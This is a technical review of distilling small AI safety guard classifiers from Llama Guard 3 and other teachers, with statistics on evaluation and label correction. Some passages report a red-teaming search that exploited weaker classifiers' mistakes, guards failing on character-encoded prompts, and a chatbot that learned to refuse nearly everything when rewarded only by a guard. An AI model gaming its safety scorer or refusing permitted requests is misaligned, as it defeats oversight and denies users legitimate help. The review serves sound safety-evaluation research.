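By analogy, grading a student of Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 4 would be safer than grading it with Llama Guard 3, though still not neutral. The analogy is limited because the students in that study learned to write answers, and much of the leakage came through style. In a separate test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was also much lower, at 5.2%, when the students learned from the generator's preferences between pairs of answers instead of from its text. A guard's student has no prose style for a judge to favour, but the test scores its verdicts, so copying the teacher's verdicts raises its score directly.

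The smallest students in the experiment showed the most leakage, which is worrying because the field uses distillation to make models smaller. Li and colleagues suspect that small models learn mostly surface features. The judges recognised their own students' answers no better than chance, so asking a judge whether it is biased won't reveal the bias.

A simple precaution is to use one model for training labels and another for test labels. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) did this for a ranking task, and a distilled student scored 0.771 while its teacher scored 0.577. If the teacher had supplied the test labels, no student could have beaten it. The two judges, built on Yi-1.5 and Llama 3, are not fully independent because they probably share training data, according to the paper.

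### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows how often the guard errs, it can sometimes work backwards from the guard's verdicts. The guard flags a share $p=r_g\pi+f_g(1-\pi)$ of all prompts. Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives in the same way:

$$\hat\pi=\frac{p-f_g}{r_g-f_g}=\frac{0.12-0.05}{0.75-0.05}=0.10$$

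The guard flagged 12% of the prompts, and the formula corrects this to the true share of unsafe prompts, 10%. The formula does not identify which prompts are unsafe, so it suits questions about overall rates, such as what share of a chatbot's replies break the policy.

The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is 0.70 here. If the guard flagged safe and unsafe prompts equally often, $J$ would be zero and the formula would be undefined. If the team knows only that the guard's recall is between 70% and 80% and its false-positive rate between 3% and 7%, the corrected share could be anywhere from 7% to 13%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses such bounds as constraints when estimating a model's failure rate.

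A team usually has to estimate the guard's error rates from a set of human labels, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In the paper's simulations, a judge recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Its raw scores were too high for models with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for those above. The usual interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the paper's interval did about 95% of the time.

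But human labels may give a more precise estimate on their own than when they are used to correct a judge's verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues compared their correction with estimating the score directly from the same human labels. If a judge is equally accurate on both classes, it has to be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can be more precise. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, none of their seven judges was good enough. The guard in the worked example isn't either. With 1,000 human labels on randomly chosen prompts, the labels alone would give the unsafe share to within about 1.9 percentage points, and the Rogan-Gladen correction to within 2.2.

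Sherwin also inverted his formulas, so that a researcher can recover a new test's true recall from its apparent scores. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes three older corrections of the same type. All of them need the reference's error rates and assume independent errors, so they fail for distilled students. For the exact copy of the guard, the correction gives a recall of 163%, which is obviously wrong. For a student that shared fewer errors with the guard, the result could be wrong but believable. If the student flagged 75 unsafe prompts and 45 safe ones, and the guard also flagged 60 and 10 of these, respectively, the corrected recall would be 91%, while the true recall would be 75%.

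*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's verdicts can make a comparison worse when the judge's error rates differ between the models it grades. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction, with one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, and the whole 95% interval had Gemma behind. The judge's $J$ was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model separately, along with the difference. A team that uses a guard to compare two chatbots would need to do the same, because the guard may be better at spotting harm in one chatbot's replies than in the other's.

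### A small human-labelled sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that makes no assumption about how the guard errs. The guard labels a large pool of $N$ prompts, and people label a small random sample of $n$ from the same source. With $g$ for the guard's verdict (1 for unsafe) and $z$ for the human label, the estimate of the unsafe share is

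$$\hat\pi=\frac{w}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(z_j-w\,g_j\big)$$

In the original method, the weight $w$ is 1, so the first term is the guard's raw figure and the second is its average error on the human-labelled sample. Ignoring sampling error, the example gives $0.12+(0.10-0.12)=0.10$.

The same method can score a detector even if it shares the guard's errors. Recall is the share of prompts that are both unsafe and flagged by the detector, divided by the share that are unsafe, and a team uses human labels to correct each share separately. For the perfect detector, the first share is 0.075 by the guard's labels, and the correction adds the 0.025 that the guard missed. For the exact copy of the guard, it is 0.12, and the correction subtracts 0.045 of false alarms. Dividing each result by the corrected unsafe share of 0.10 gives the correct recalls, 100% and 75%.

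*PPI++* (2023) chooses the weight $w$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $w$, even if the guard is biased. A poor guard gets a weight near zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the example, the best weight is about 0.6. With a very large pool and 1,000 human labels, the margin of error on the unsafe share shrinks from 1.9 to 1.4 percentage points, so using the guard's verdicts reduces the human labelling needed by about 40%.

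In Fiedler's biology comparison, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and the interval still did not include the true value. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tested whether a model's failure rate was below a set limit. Prediction-powered methods usually did better than a test that used estimates of the judge's error rates, but not better than the same test with the exact rates.

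The savings depend on having enough labels to set the weight. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that having to estimate the correlation between the guard's verdicts and the truth reduces these savings, especially when labels are scarce. Rare harms quickly make labels scarce. If one prompt in a hundred is unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten unsafe prompts, too few to measure recall well.

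The human-labelled sample also has to resemble the pool. Suppose a team reuses an old set in which half the prompts are unsafe, and the guard flags 40% of them all. The correction then adds 10 points, and the estimate becomes 22% instead of 10%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 10%, because it uses only the guard's error rates on each class. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it for this reason. The choice depends on whether it is safer to assume that the guard errs at the same rates on both sets or that the human-labelled prompts are a fair sample of the pool.

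### Reviewing only the disagreements

Human reviewers could check only the prompts where the detector and the guard disagree. This works well for the perfect detector. It disagrees with the guard on 70 of the 1,000 prompts, the reviewers side with the detector each time, and its F1 rises from 0.68 to the correct 1.0.

The review makes the student's score less accurate. The student and teacher disagree on 20 prompts, and the reviewers side with each of them on 10. Correcting those labels raises the student's F1 from 0.92 to 0.96, further from the true 0.68, because nobody has reviewed the 40 false alarms and 20 misses that the two models share. The exact copy never disagrees with the guard, so the reviewers have nothing to check and its score stays at 1.0.

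In discrepancy analysis, medical researchers run a third test only on the samples where two tests disagree, then use its results to correct the scores. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says this is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. Some laboratories run the third test but don't let it change the scores. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test agreed with the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements. The investigators reported this but did not reclassify any result, because they had retested only the disagreements and the third test was imperfect too.

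The prompts on which two models disagree are enough to tell which makes fewer mistakes, because on every other prompt both are right or both are wrong. The 10–10 split therefore correctly shows that the student is as accurate as its teacher, but to measure how accurate they are, people also have to label a random sample of the prompts on which the models agree. Shared false alarms take few labels to find, because 40 of the 110 prompts that both models flagged are safe, and a sample of 50 would include about 18 of them. Shared misses take more labels, because only 20 of the 870 prompts that both models let through are unsafe, and a sample of 50 would include about one.

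## Experiments that compress Llama Guard 3

In 2024 two teams used Llama Guard 3 8B to train much smaller guards. Lee and colleagues, who presented HarmAug at ICLR in 2025, trained a different kind of model with about 5% of the teacher's parameters. Fedorov and colleagues at Meta compressed a small Llama model until it fit on a phone.

### HarmAug

The HarmAug student is DeBERTa-v3-large, a Microsoft model with 435 million parameters. It reads the whole text at once and outputs a probability that the text is unsafe, instead of generating an answer as Llama Guard does.

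Lee and colleagues started with the training portion of WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts and replies with harm labels. They thought its harmful prompts were too similar for a small model to generalize from, so they got Gemma 1.1, a small chat model from Google, to write 100,000 more. Clustering software grouped the original prompts into 65 clusters by similarity and the expanded set into 332.

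Each new instruction went into the training set three times, once with a refusal, once with a harmful reply, and once with no reply. Llama Guard 3 labelled every version. The student therefore had to learn that a reply can be safe when the request isn't. In an example that Lee and colleagues published with the model, a request for bomb-making instructions scores 0.9999 on its own and 0.0000 when a refusal follows it.

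They tested the student on four public datasets, none of which took its labels from Llama Guard 3. These are the average scores.

| Model | Parameters | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8B | 0.708 | 0.772 |
| Student, plain distillation | 435M | 0.727 | 0.796 |
| Student, with randomly edited prompts | 435M | 0.713 | 0.816 |
| Student, with HarmAug | 435M | 0.736 | 0.836 |
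| WildGuard | 7B | 0.748 | not available |

Plain distillation applied the two-part loss to WildGuardMix alone. Adding the synthetic instructions raised AUPRC by 4 points, far more than the standard deviation of about 0.6 points between training runs. F1 rose by only 0.8 points, which could be chance, since its standard deviation was 0.6 to 0.8 points. The synthetic data mostly improved how the student ranked prompts, so a developer might have to choose a new threshold to benefit much from it.

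About half of the AUPRC gain didn't require any new harmful instructions. Randomly swapping, inserting and deleting words in the existing prompts raised AUPRC to 0.816, although it lowered F1. When Lee and colleagues removed the versions without a reply from HarmAug, AUPRC fell to 0.763, which is worse than plain distillation. Two of the four tests contain only prompts, so the student needed training on prompts without replies.

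### Did the student beat its teacher?

On average it did, but the separate tests give a less impressive picture.

| Test | Teacher F1 | HarmAug F1 | Teacher AUPRC | HarmAug AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.806 | 0.724 | 0.887 | 0.879 |
| HarmBench | 0.855 | 0.833 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.685 | 0.758 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| ToxicChat | 0.486 | 0.628 | 0.482 | 0.755 |

The student's lead comes from ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real chatbot users. Without that test, the teacher is slightly ahead on both measures, with an average F1 of 0.782 against 0.771 and an average AUPRC of 0.867 against 0.863. The AUPRC gap is too small to mean much, and with the slightly different teacher scores that Lee and colleagues list in their appendix, the student leads by 0.002. The two sets of teacher scores probably also explain why they claim a win on OpenAI's test, where the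 student's 0.879 beats the teacher's 0.875 in the appendix but not its 0.887 in the main table.

The student's advantage over Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat looks real. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), which later used the student as its automatic scorer, reports that the student caught 81% of the harmful ToxicChat prompts and the teacher 49%, with false-positive rates of 7.2% and 4.4%. But the first Llama Guard, which used a different taxonomy, had an AUPRC of 0.700 on ToxicChat in Lee and colleagues' tests. Llama Guard 3's low score is therefore probably due in large part to a mismatch between its taxonomy and ToxicChat's definition of harmful.

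A simpler explanation for the WildGuardMix result is that the student had trained on another portion of the same dataset and the teacher, as far as anyone has reported, had not. WildGuard, which was also trained on that dataset, scored an F1 of 0.750 on this test, and the student from plain distillation scored 0.751. A 71-million-parameter version of the student also beat the teacher, scoring 0.703, but it was well behind the teacher on the other three tests, so a small model can evidently match Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardMix and still be a much worse guard.

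The student also had help that its teacher couldn't give. The loss gave the WildGuardMix labels the same weight as the teacher's verdicts. Lee and colleagues used hard labels for the teacher, so when the teacher called a prompt safe and the dataset called it unsafe, the student's target was

$$q^{*}=0.5\times 0+0.5\times 1=0.5$$

The two labels cancelled out, and similar prompts decided which way the student leaned.

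Lee and colleagues' distilled student outperformed its teacher, Llama Guard 3, even without synthetic prompts. They don't report a control that trains the same student on the WildGuardMix labels without a teacher ($\lambda=1$), so it's unclear how much of the student's accuracy came from Llama Guard 3. A team that already has a large labelled dataset should try that control first, because it might not need a teacher.

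### Which choices mattered

Changing the student model affected the scores more than changing the data did. Lee and colleagues trained several models on the same mixture of WildGuardMix and synthetic prompts and got the following average scores.

| Student | Parameters | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large | 435M | 0.736 | 0.836 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 0.704 | 0.816 |
| DeBERTa-base | 184M | 0.709 | 0.809 |
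| DeBERTa-small | 142M | 0.678 | 0.795 |
| BERT-large | 335M | 0.686 | 0.784 |
| DeBERTa-xsmall | 71M | 0.644 | 0.759 |
| Qwen2 | 494M | 0.691 | 0.706 |

Bigger students did better within the DeBERTa family, but size did not reliably predict performance across families. Qwen2, the largest student and the only one built to generate text, had the lowest AUPRC, and DeBERTa-base beat BERT-large with little more than half the parameters. This fits the theoretical point that a student's errors depend on how it represents text as well as on its labels, although these scores can't show which of the teacher's errors each student repeated.

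AUPRC kept rising as the synthetic set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 examples, but each addition helped less. Lee and colleagues suspect that Gemma produced repetitive instructions because it generated each one without access to the earlier ones.

They also tried five other models to write the instructions. All five beat plain distillation on AUPRC, scoring from 0.812 to 0.822, but none matched Gemma's 0.836, even though Gemma was the smallest. If they chose Gemma because of these results, the headline figure is slightly inflated, since the scores come from the same four tests.

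Hard labels gave a higher AUPRC than soft labels at every temperature tested. This may be because Llama Guard 3's probabilities are too extreme, or not extreme enough, to be useful here. The result does not establish a general rule for guards, because the comparison involved only one teacher and one main student.

The student took about a quarter of the teacher's time per token on the same graphics card, and its peak memory use was 3.4 GB, compared with 28.8 GB for the teacher. It did only 0.6% as much arithmetic, but its running time didn't fall in proportion, partly because DeBERTa can't use FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up this type of model. The 71-million-parameter student took 9% of the teacher's time and used at most 0.9 GB of memory.

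### Standing in for the teacher

Before releasing a chatbot, developers sometimes train a second model to find prompts that draw harmful answers from the chatbot, and a guard scores each attempt. Lee and colleagues also tested whether the student could replace Llama Guard 3 as the scorer. Using the student cut the second model's training time from 17 hours 23 minutes to 9 hours 8 minutes.

A search like this tends to exploit its scorer's mistakes, so it is useful to check the results with the teacher. The student gave an average harm score of 0.83 during training, and Llama Guard 3 gave the finished prompts an average of 0.82. When two older hate-speech classifiers did the scoring, they gave averages of 0.84, but Llama Guard 3 gave the finished prompts zero, which shows that the search had exploited the older classifiers' mistakes.

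That is good evidence of fidelity on prompts the student rates as harmful, but not of accuracy, because the teacher was the reference.

Both models were clearly weak on encoded text, with an AUPRC below 0.5 on CipherChat, a test that replaces ordinary writing with character codes. A random ranking would have an AUPRC about equal to the share of unsafe items in the test. Lee and colleagues then trained each model further on a mixture of CipherChat and WildGuardMix. The student's AUPRC rose above 0.9 on CipherChat and stayed above 0.8 on WildGuardMix, while the teacher still performed poorly. Both models trained for 200 steps at the same learning rate, and those settings may not have suited the larger teacher.

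A small model trained only on ordinary text would probably fail on character codes whichever model taught it, so the shared failure doesn't show that the student inherited the weakness from its teacher. To show that it did, the experiment would need a second DeBERTa trained with a different teacher, preferably one that could read the encoded prompts.

### Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4

Meta's student began as Llama 3.2 1B, a general-purpose model. According to *Llama Guard 3 1B*, the release documentation, the engineers first removed the parts that seemed to contribute least. To find them, they ran about 1,000 batches of text through the model and measured how much each layer changed its input and how strongly individual neurons responded. They kept 12 layers, with 6,400 neurons in the widest part of each, for a total of 1.12 billion parameters. They then retrained the model on labelled conversations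 to repair the damage from pruning.

The distillation took place during that retraining. Besides learning from the training labels, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token of the answer. These probabilities are soft labels, and they contain more information than HarmAug's two classes could. After "unsafe", a Llama Guard answer names the harm category from a list of 13, so the teacher's probabilities can show that a message is most likely hate but could also be a violent crime. Hinton's argument for learning from the probabilities of wrong answers therefore applies better here than to a safe-or-unsafe verdict.

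The engineers also reduced the precision of the weights from the usual 16 bits to 4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so nearby weights are rounded to the same value. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, for instance, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2.

The last step was to shrink the output layer. Llama models can produce about 128,000 different tokens, but a guard needs only 20 of them, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the digits in the category codes. Deleting the rest cut the layer from 262.6 million parameters to about 41,000 and saved 131 MB without changing the answers. At half a byte each, 1.12 billion weights take about 560 MB, and subtracting 131 MB leaves roughly the 0.4 GB that Fedorov and colleagues list.

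Distillation added 1.3 F1 points, which Meta's documentation calls a substantial improvement. That description seems too strong. The HarmAug students' F1 varied by more than half a point from run to run, so a gain of 1.3 points is probably more than noise but isn't large. Meta doesn't report a comparison with training on the teacher's hard labels, so it's unclear whether the teacher's probabilities helped more than those labels would have.

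The documentation lists Llama Guard 3 8B as the teacher, so Fedorov and colleagues probably mention Llama Guard 2 in their introduction by mistake. If the teacher was Llama Guard 2, the comparison below is between the student and its teacher's successor.

### Teacher and student by language

Meta compared the two on an internal test in ten languages. Apart from the higher Hindi F1, the figures below come from the documentation.

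| Language | Teacher F1 | Student F1 | Teacher false-positive rate | Student false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.939 | 0.904 | 4.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.943 | 0.873 | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.877 | 0.835 | 3.2% | 14.5% |
| Italian | 0.873 | 0.897 | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| Spanish | 0.875 | 0.852 | 2.3% | 10.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.860 | 0.830 | 6.0% | 10.9% |
| Hindi | 0.871 | 0.782 or 0.564 | 5.0% | 11.4% |
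| Vietnamese | 0.890 | 0.792 | 3.4% | 17.1% |
| Indonesian | 0.915 | 0.833 | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| Thai | 0.834 | 0.831 | 3.0% | 11.4% |

Fedorov and colleagues report an F1 of 0.782 for the student on Hindi, but the documentation lists 0.564. A score of 0.782 would be a moderate loss, while 0.564 would make the guard hard to recommend for Hindi. The test set is internal, so outsiders can't rerun the test to find out which figure is right.

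Users would notice a bigger gap between the student and its teacher than the F1 scores suggest, because the student raises more false alarms. Averaged over the ten languages, the false-positive rate rises from about 4% to about 11%. Of 1,000 harmless messages in Vietnamese, the teacher would flag 34 and the student 171. In Italian, the student has a higher F1 than the teacher despite many more false alarms, so it must also catch more of the unsafe messages. Some of the difference may therefore come from the threshold, since the student flags more messages of both kinds. A stricter threshold might bring the false-positive rate much of the way back to the teacher's while lowering recall, but scores at a single threshold can't show how much each would change.

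Most of the loss in F1 seems to come from using a smaller model rather than from compressing it. Meta also released an uncompressed 1B guard, which averaged 0.821 F1 over the ten languages. The compressed student had the same average despite its lower Hindi score. The uncompressed guard had a lower false-positive rate, about 8%. In Italian the two have the same F1 and false-positive rate, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

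The documentation also includes one public test, XSTest, which contains many harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. On XSTest, the student's F1 was 0.737 and the teacher's was 0.884, a gap about four times as wide as on the internal English test. The student's false-positive rate was 15.2%, compared with 4.4% for the teacher.

GPT-4's results suggest that the internal test favors Meta's guards. Meta gave GPT-4 the same list of harm categories but no extra training. GPT-4 scored 0.805 on the internal test in English, far below the student's 0.904, but 0.895 on XSTest, above both student and teacher. The internal test follows the policy on which Meta trained its guards, and Meta warns that this kind of match helps a guard's score. Both Llama Guards share that advantage, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing either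 with GPT-4.

Meta's experiment is good evidence that a guard can shrink to 0.4 GB and still be usable in English. It is much weaker evidence about distillation, because that was only one of several steps. HarmAug is more useful to a developer choosing data and a student, because Lee and colleagues changed one thing at a time and repeated their runs on public tests. Neither team published how often the student agrees with its teacher on the items the teacher gets wrong, which would settle how far the student copies the teacher.

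### Later work with these models

Some of the HarmAug researchers later studied when a small guard needs help from a large one. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's uncompressed 1B guard with Llama Guard 3 8B on the WildGuardMix test. The 1B guard had an F1 score of 0.670, and the 8B guard had 0.705. The researchers then calculated that a perfect switch, using the 8B guard only on items where it was right and the 1B guard was wrong, would reach 0.810 while using the 8B guard for 5% of the items.

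The rise from 0.705 to 0.810 comes entirely from items that the 1B guard got right and the larger model got wrong, so the 1B guard doesn't repeat all of the larger model's mistakes. This result doesn't clearly apply to distilled models, however, because Meta's documentation describes distillation only for the pruned version. A perfect switch, which picks the correct model whenever either is right, also inflates the score of any pair of models that err on different items, even when one of them is right only by luck.

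In practice, a switch has to predict which items need the 8B guard instead of the 1B guard. The 1B guard's uncertainty predicted this poorly, with an F1 of 0.29. A small network that used the 1B guard's internal representation of the text did better, with an F1 of 0.54. The 1B guard is therefore often confident on items that it gets wrong and the 8B guard gets right, which limits how much a developer can save by sending only the uncertain cases to a larger model.

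Llama Guard 3 is still a popular teacher. In 2026, da Cruz Filho and colleagues used it to train student models that run without a graphics card. However, it is now dated as a standard to match. *RealGuard* (2026) compares guards on harmful replies from five datasets. Llama Guard 3 8B had a weighted F1 of 65.1% and caught 54% of the harmful replies. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 79.2% when its "controversial" label was counted as unsafe.

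The two scored almost the same on HarmBench and XSTest. Most of Qwen3Guard's advantage came from SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, where it led by about 20 points, so differences in policy may again explain part of the gap. Still, a developer who wants a small guard today can download one that outscores the 2024 teacher on most of these tests and has fewer parameters than Meta's compressed student.

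## Experiments with other teachers and training signals

The Llama Guard 3 students learned from verdicts and probabilities. Other teams have given students labelled examples to look up, labels that a larger model had cleaned, written reasoning, or the internal states of the chatbot being monitored. Only the last experiment below uses an existing guard as the teacher. The others use general-purpose language models or classifiers that a team trained for the purpose.

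### Looking up labelled examples

A guard can misjudge a prompt because it lacks a single fact. Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*, give the example of a request to a music app for "songs like 'I Deserve to Bleed'", which a guard may classify as unsafe if it has no information about the song. ADRAG, the guard they developed at Apple, looks up similar prompts before classifying a new one.

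An embedding model converts each new prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system then finds the stored prompts with the closest vectors and places them, with their labels, before the new prompt. The student classifies the whole text. For the frozen-laptop question, the search might return "How do I kill a process in Linux?" with the label "safe". The search adds about 2 milliseconds, bringing the total to under 6 milliseconds, compared with about 47 for WildGuard.

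The operator can add examples to the store without retraining the student. New examples can come from user reports, from staff who review flagged prompts, or from a language model that writes examples of a new threat. This could quickly fix a blind spot the student inherited from its teacher. The benchmark results don't test this use, because Guo and colleagues built the store for those tests in advance from training data.

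Retrieval also introduces errors. The harmless sentence "I don't like the black color" can retrieve a racist one with similar wording. Guo and colleagues therefore trained the teacher, a 395-million-parameter version of the text classifier ModernBERT, on both clean and damaged inputs. An attack model wrote misleading examples and received a higher reward the more confidently the teacher got them wrong. The researchers also varied the search method and loosened the similarity cutoff to bring in less relevant examples, and they added random typos and reordered words to imitate careless users.

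The student has 149 million parameters. At first only the teacher trains. Then both train together, with the student matching the teacher's current probabilities. Finally, the teacher stays fixed while the student keeps training to match it. The best results came from giving the teacher's probabilities a weight of 0.6 and the dataset's labels 0.4.

Lee and colleagues did not report a HarmAug student trained without a teacher, but Guo and colleagues ran that control.

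| Model | Training | Settings tried | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 395M (teacher) | Retrieved and damaged examples | 100 | 0.831 |
| 149M | The same, without a teacher | 600 | 0.792 |
| 149M (student) | Distilled from the 395M model | 100 | 0.821 |

Distillation added 2.9 points, even though the team tried six times as many settings when training the small model without a teacher. This is better evidence than HarmAug's that a teacher can help when labelled data is already available. However, each figure is the best result from a search over settings, and the table doesn't show how much results varied between repeated runs.

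A separate experiment measured what retrieval and damaged inputs each contributed. Trained on only one dataset, the 395M model averaged 0.557 without retrieval, 0.563 with it, and 0.600 with both retrieval and damaged inputs. A student distilled from that last model reached 0.592. On Dynahate, a hate-speech dataset where 71% of the retrieved examples had the opposite label to the prompt, retrieval alone lowered F1 from 0.528 to 0.471. Adding damaged inputs to the training raised it back to 0.516.

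Some of the improvement may come from retrieving examples for more prompts. The version without damaged inputs accepted only close matches, so it found examples for 14% of ToxicChat prompts. The other version used a looser cutoff and found them for 79%.

### How close ADRAG comes to WildGuard

Guo and colleagues report that the student reaches 98.5% of the performance of WildGuard, which they used as a baseline and not as a teacher. This figure matches the ratio of the two models' plain averages over the eight test sets they call out-of-domain, where the student scores 0.849 and WildGuard 0.862. Over all ten test sets, the student leads 0.857 to 0.843 because it does much better on Dynahate, which was part of its training data.

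Most of that performance doesn't depend on the new method. An ordinary 395M ModernBERT, without retrieval or a teacher, averages 0.842 on the same eight tests, or 97.7% of WildGuard's score. The student scores slightly higher with well under half the parameters.

"Out-of-domain" also needs some qualification because, according to the paper's appendix, the store contained the training portion of every dataset. When the student judged a ToxicChat test prompt, it could therefore consult other ToxicChat prompts with their labels, which WildGuard could not. A company with labelled examples of its own traffic would have the same advantage, but the scores don't measure how the student would do on traffic without labelled examples.

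The scores also look high because they are weighted F1, which averages the F1 for unsafe and safe prompts in proportion to their numbers. On ToxicChat, where most prompts are safe, Llama Guard 3 gets a weighted F1 of 0.925. Lee and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.486 for the same guard on the harmful prompts alone.

### Labels cleaned by a larger model

Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team behind Qwen3Guard, used a teacher to correct the training data. Humans labelled some of the 1.19 million examples, and several large Qwen models voted on labels for the rest. The votes reached an F1 above 0.9 on a small human-labelled set, which still leaves many errors in a dataset of this size.

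To find wrong labels, the team split the data into two halves. They trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on one half and used it to revise the labels on the other, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The split matters because a model can memorize a wrong label it was trained on. A model that hasn't seen the example has to judge it from similar ones, most of which may be labeled correctly.

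This procedure should remove scattered errors, but it is much less likely to remove systematic ones, because the same Qwen models voted on both halves. If they all voted "safe" on harmful requests framed as fiction, the 32B teacher would learn that mistake from the first half and confirm it in the second.

Qwen compared the 4-billion-parameter guard before and after the revision. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe.

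| Average F1 gain, in points | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | +0.47 | +1.10 |
| Replies | +0.50 | +0.76 |

All four averages rose, but they come from a single pair of training runs. The HarmAug student's F1 varied by 0.6 to 0.8 points between runs, so some of the improvement could be chance. The gain on prompts in strict mode comes entirely from ToxicChat, which rose by 3.3 points, since the changes on the other six tests add up to zero.

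### The "controversial" label

The team had created the "controversial" label before this revision, by a similar method. In early experiments, they found that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made the guard more permissive, so that it passed some borderline prompts it had previously flagged. They then trained two models on each half of the data, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, and had both label the other half. Where the two disagreed, the example became "controversial". (Qwen describes the model trained on extra safe examples as the strict one, which contradicts the early finding and is probably a slip.)

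The label therefore marks examples whose verdict depends on the training mix. People may well disagree about many of these examples too, but the method doesn't test for that.

The next table shows F1 for the 4B guard on prompts, before the labels were cleaned. The last row averages all seven prompt tests.

| Test | Two labels | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
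| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Average of seven | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

The third label lets the operator match the guard to a policy, which can add 10 points on a permissive test such as ToxicChat, but it doesn't make the guard more accurate on average in either mode. Choosing the better mode for each test raises the average to 89.4. Changing the threshold of the two-label guard might have a similar effect, but Qwen tested that guard at only one setting.

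The choice of mode also affects published comparisons. Qwen's average of 90.0 for the 8B guard on English prompts uses the better mode for each test. In either mode alone, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 that Qwen reports for PolyGuard, a 7-billion-parameter multilingual guard. The lower figure is a more realistic estimate because an operator has to pick a mode without knowing the right answers.

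### A guard's verdict as a reward

A guard's scores can also be used to train a chatbot. Qwen used the 4B Qwen3Guard to score a small chatbot's replies during reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each reply it classified as safe and 0 for any other. The chatbot learned to refuse almost everything. With its step-by-step thinking switched off, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. After the team added a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, the rate fell to 5.3%.

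The chatbot had been trained to score well with Qwen3Guard, so the team used two other models to grade the final version. WildGuard rated 98.1% of its replies safe, while Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model, rated 86.5% safe. Without human labels, there is no way to tell which figure is more accurate.

### Reasoning traces

Some guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. A teacher can supply such reasoning for the student to imitate, so that the student learns from the reasons for a verdict as well as the verdict itself. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, found that guards trained this way needed significantly fewer training examples to do about as well as others. Their study concentrated on custom policies, which a guard first receives when it is in use. Because reasoning takes time, they also trained guards that let an operator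 switch it off.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested whether the reasoning itself improves accuracy. The training data came from GuardReasoner, an earlier reasoning guard, and contained 127,465 conversations, each with verdicts and a written explanation. Na trained two versions of the same base model, one to write the explanation and then the verdicts, and the other to write only the verdicts. Everything else stayed the same, and the scores are averages of three runs.

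| Base model | Parameters | F1 with reasoning | F1 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220M | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395M | not applicable | 82.90 |

For Llama, the difference of 0.07 points is negligible compared with the variation of up to 0.4 points between runs. T5 lost 7 points when it had to reason. Na gives the T5 result less weight because a model of T5's type may handle its own generated text poorly for reasons unrelated to safety.

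ModernBERT only classifies text, so it can't write explanations. Na's version, LeanGuard, still scored higher than the released GuardReasoner models (82.05 with 1 billion parameters and 82.50 with 3 billion) and needed about a hundredth of the computation. The models also differ in architecture, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Na extends the conclusion to 3B models, but the like-for-like test covered only the 1B Llama and T5.

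The reasoning may have little effect because the guard's verdict is usually set before the reasoning starts. When Na had the reasoning guard write new explanations for the same inputs, the verdict changed on only about 5% of them. A simple classifier applied to the guard's internal state rated the input as harmful with about the same confidence near the start of an explanation as at the end. The 5% figure is weak evidence by itself, because the verdict would be just as stable if reasoning always changed a wrong initial verdict to the right one. The training runs without reasoning are stronger evidence.

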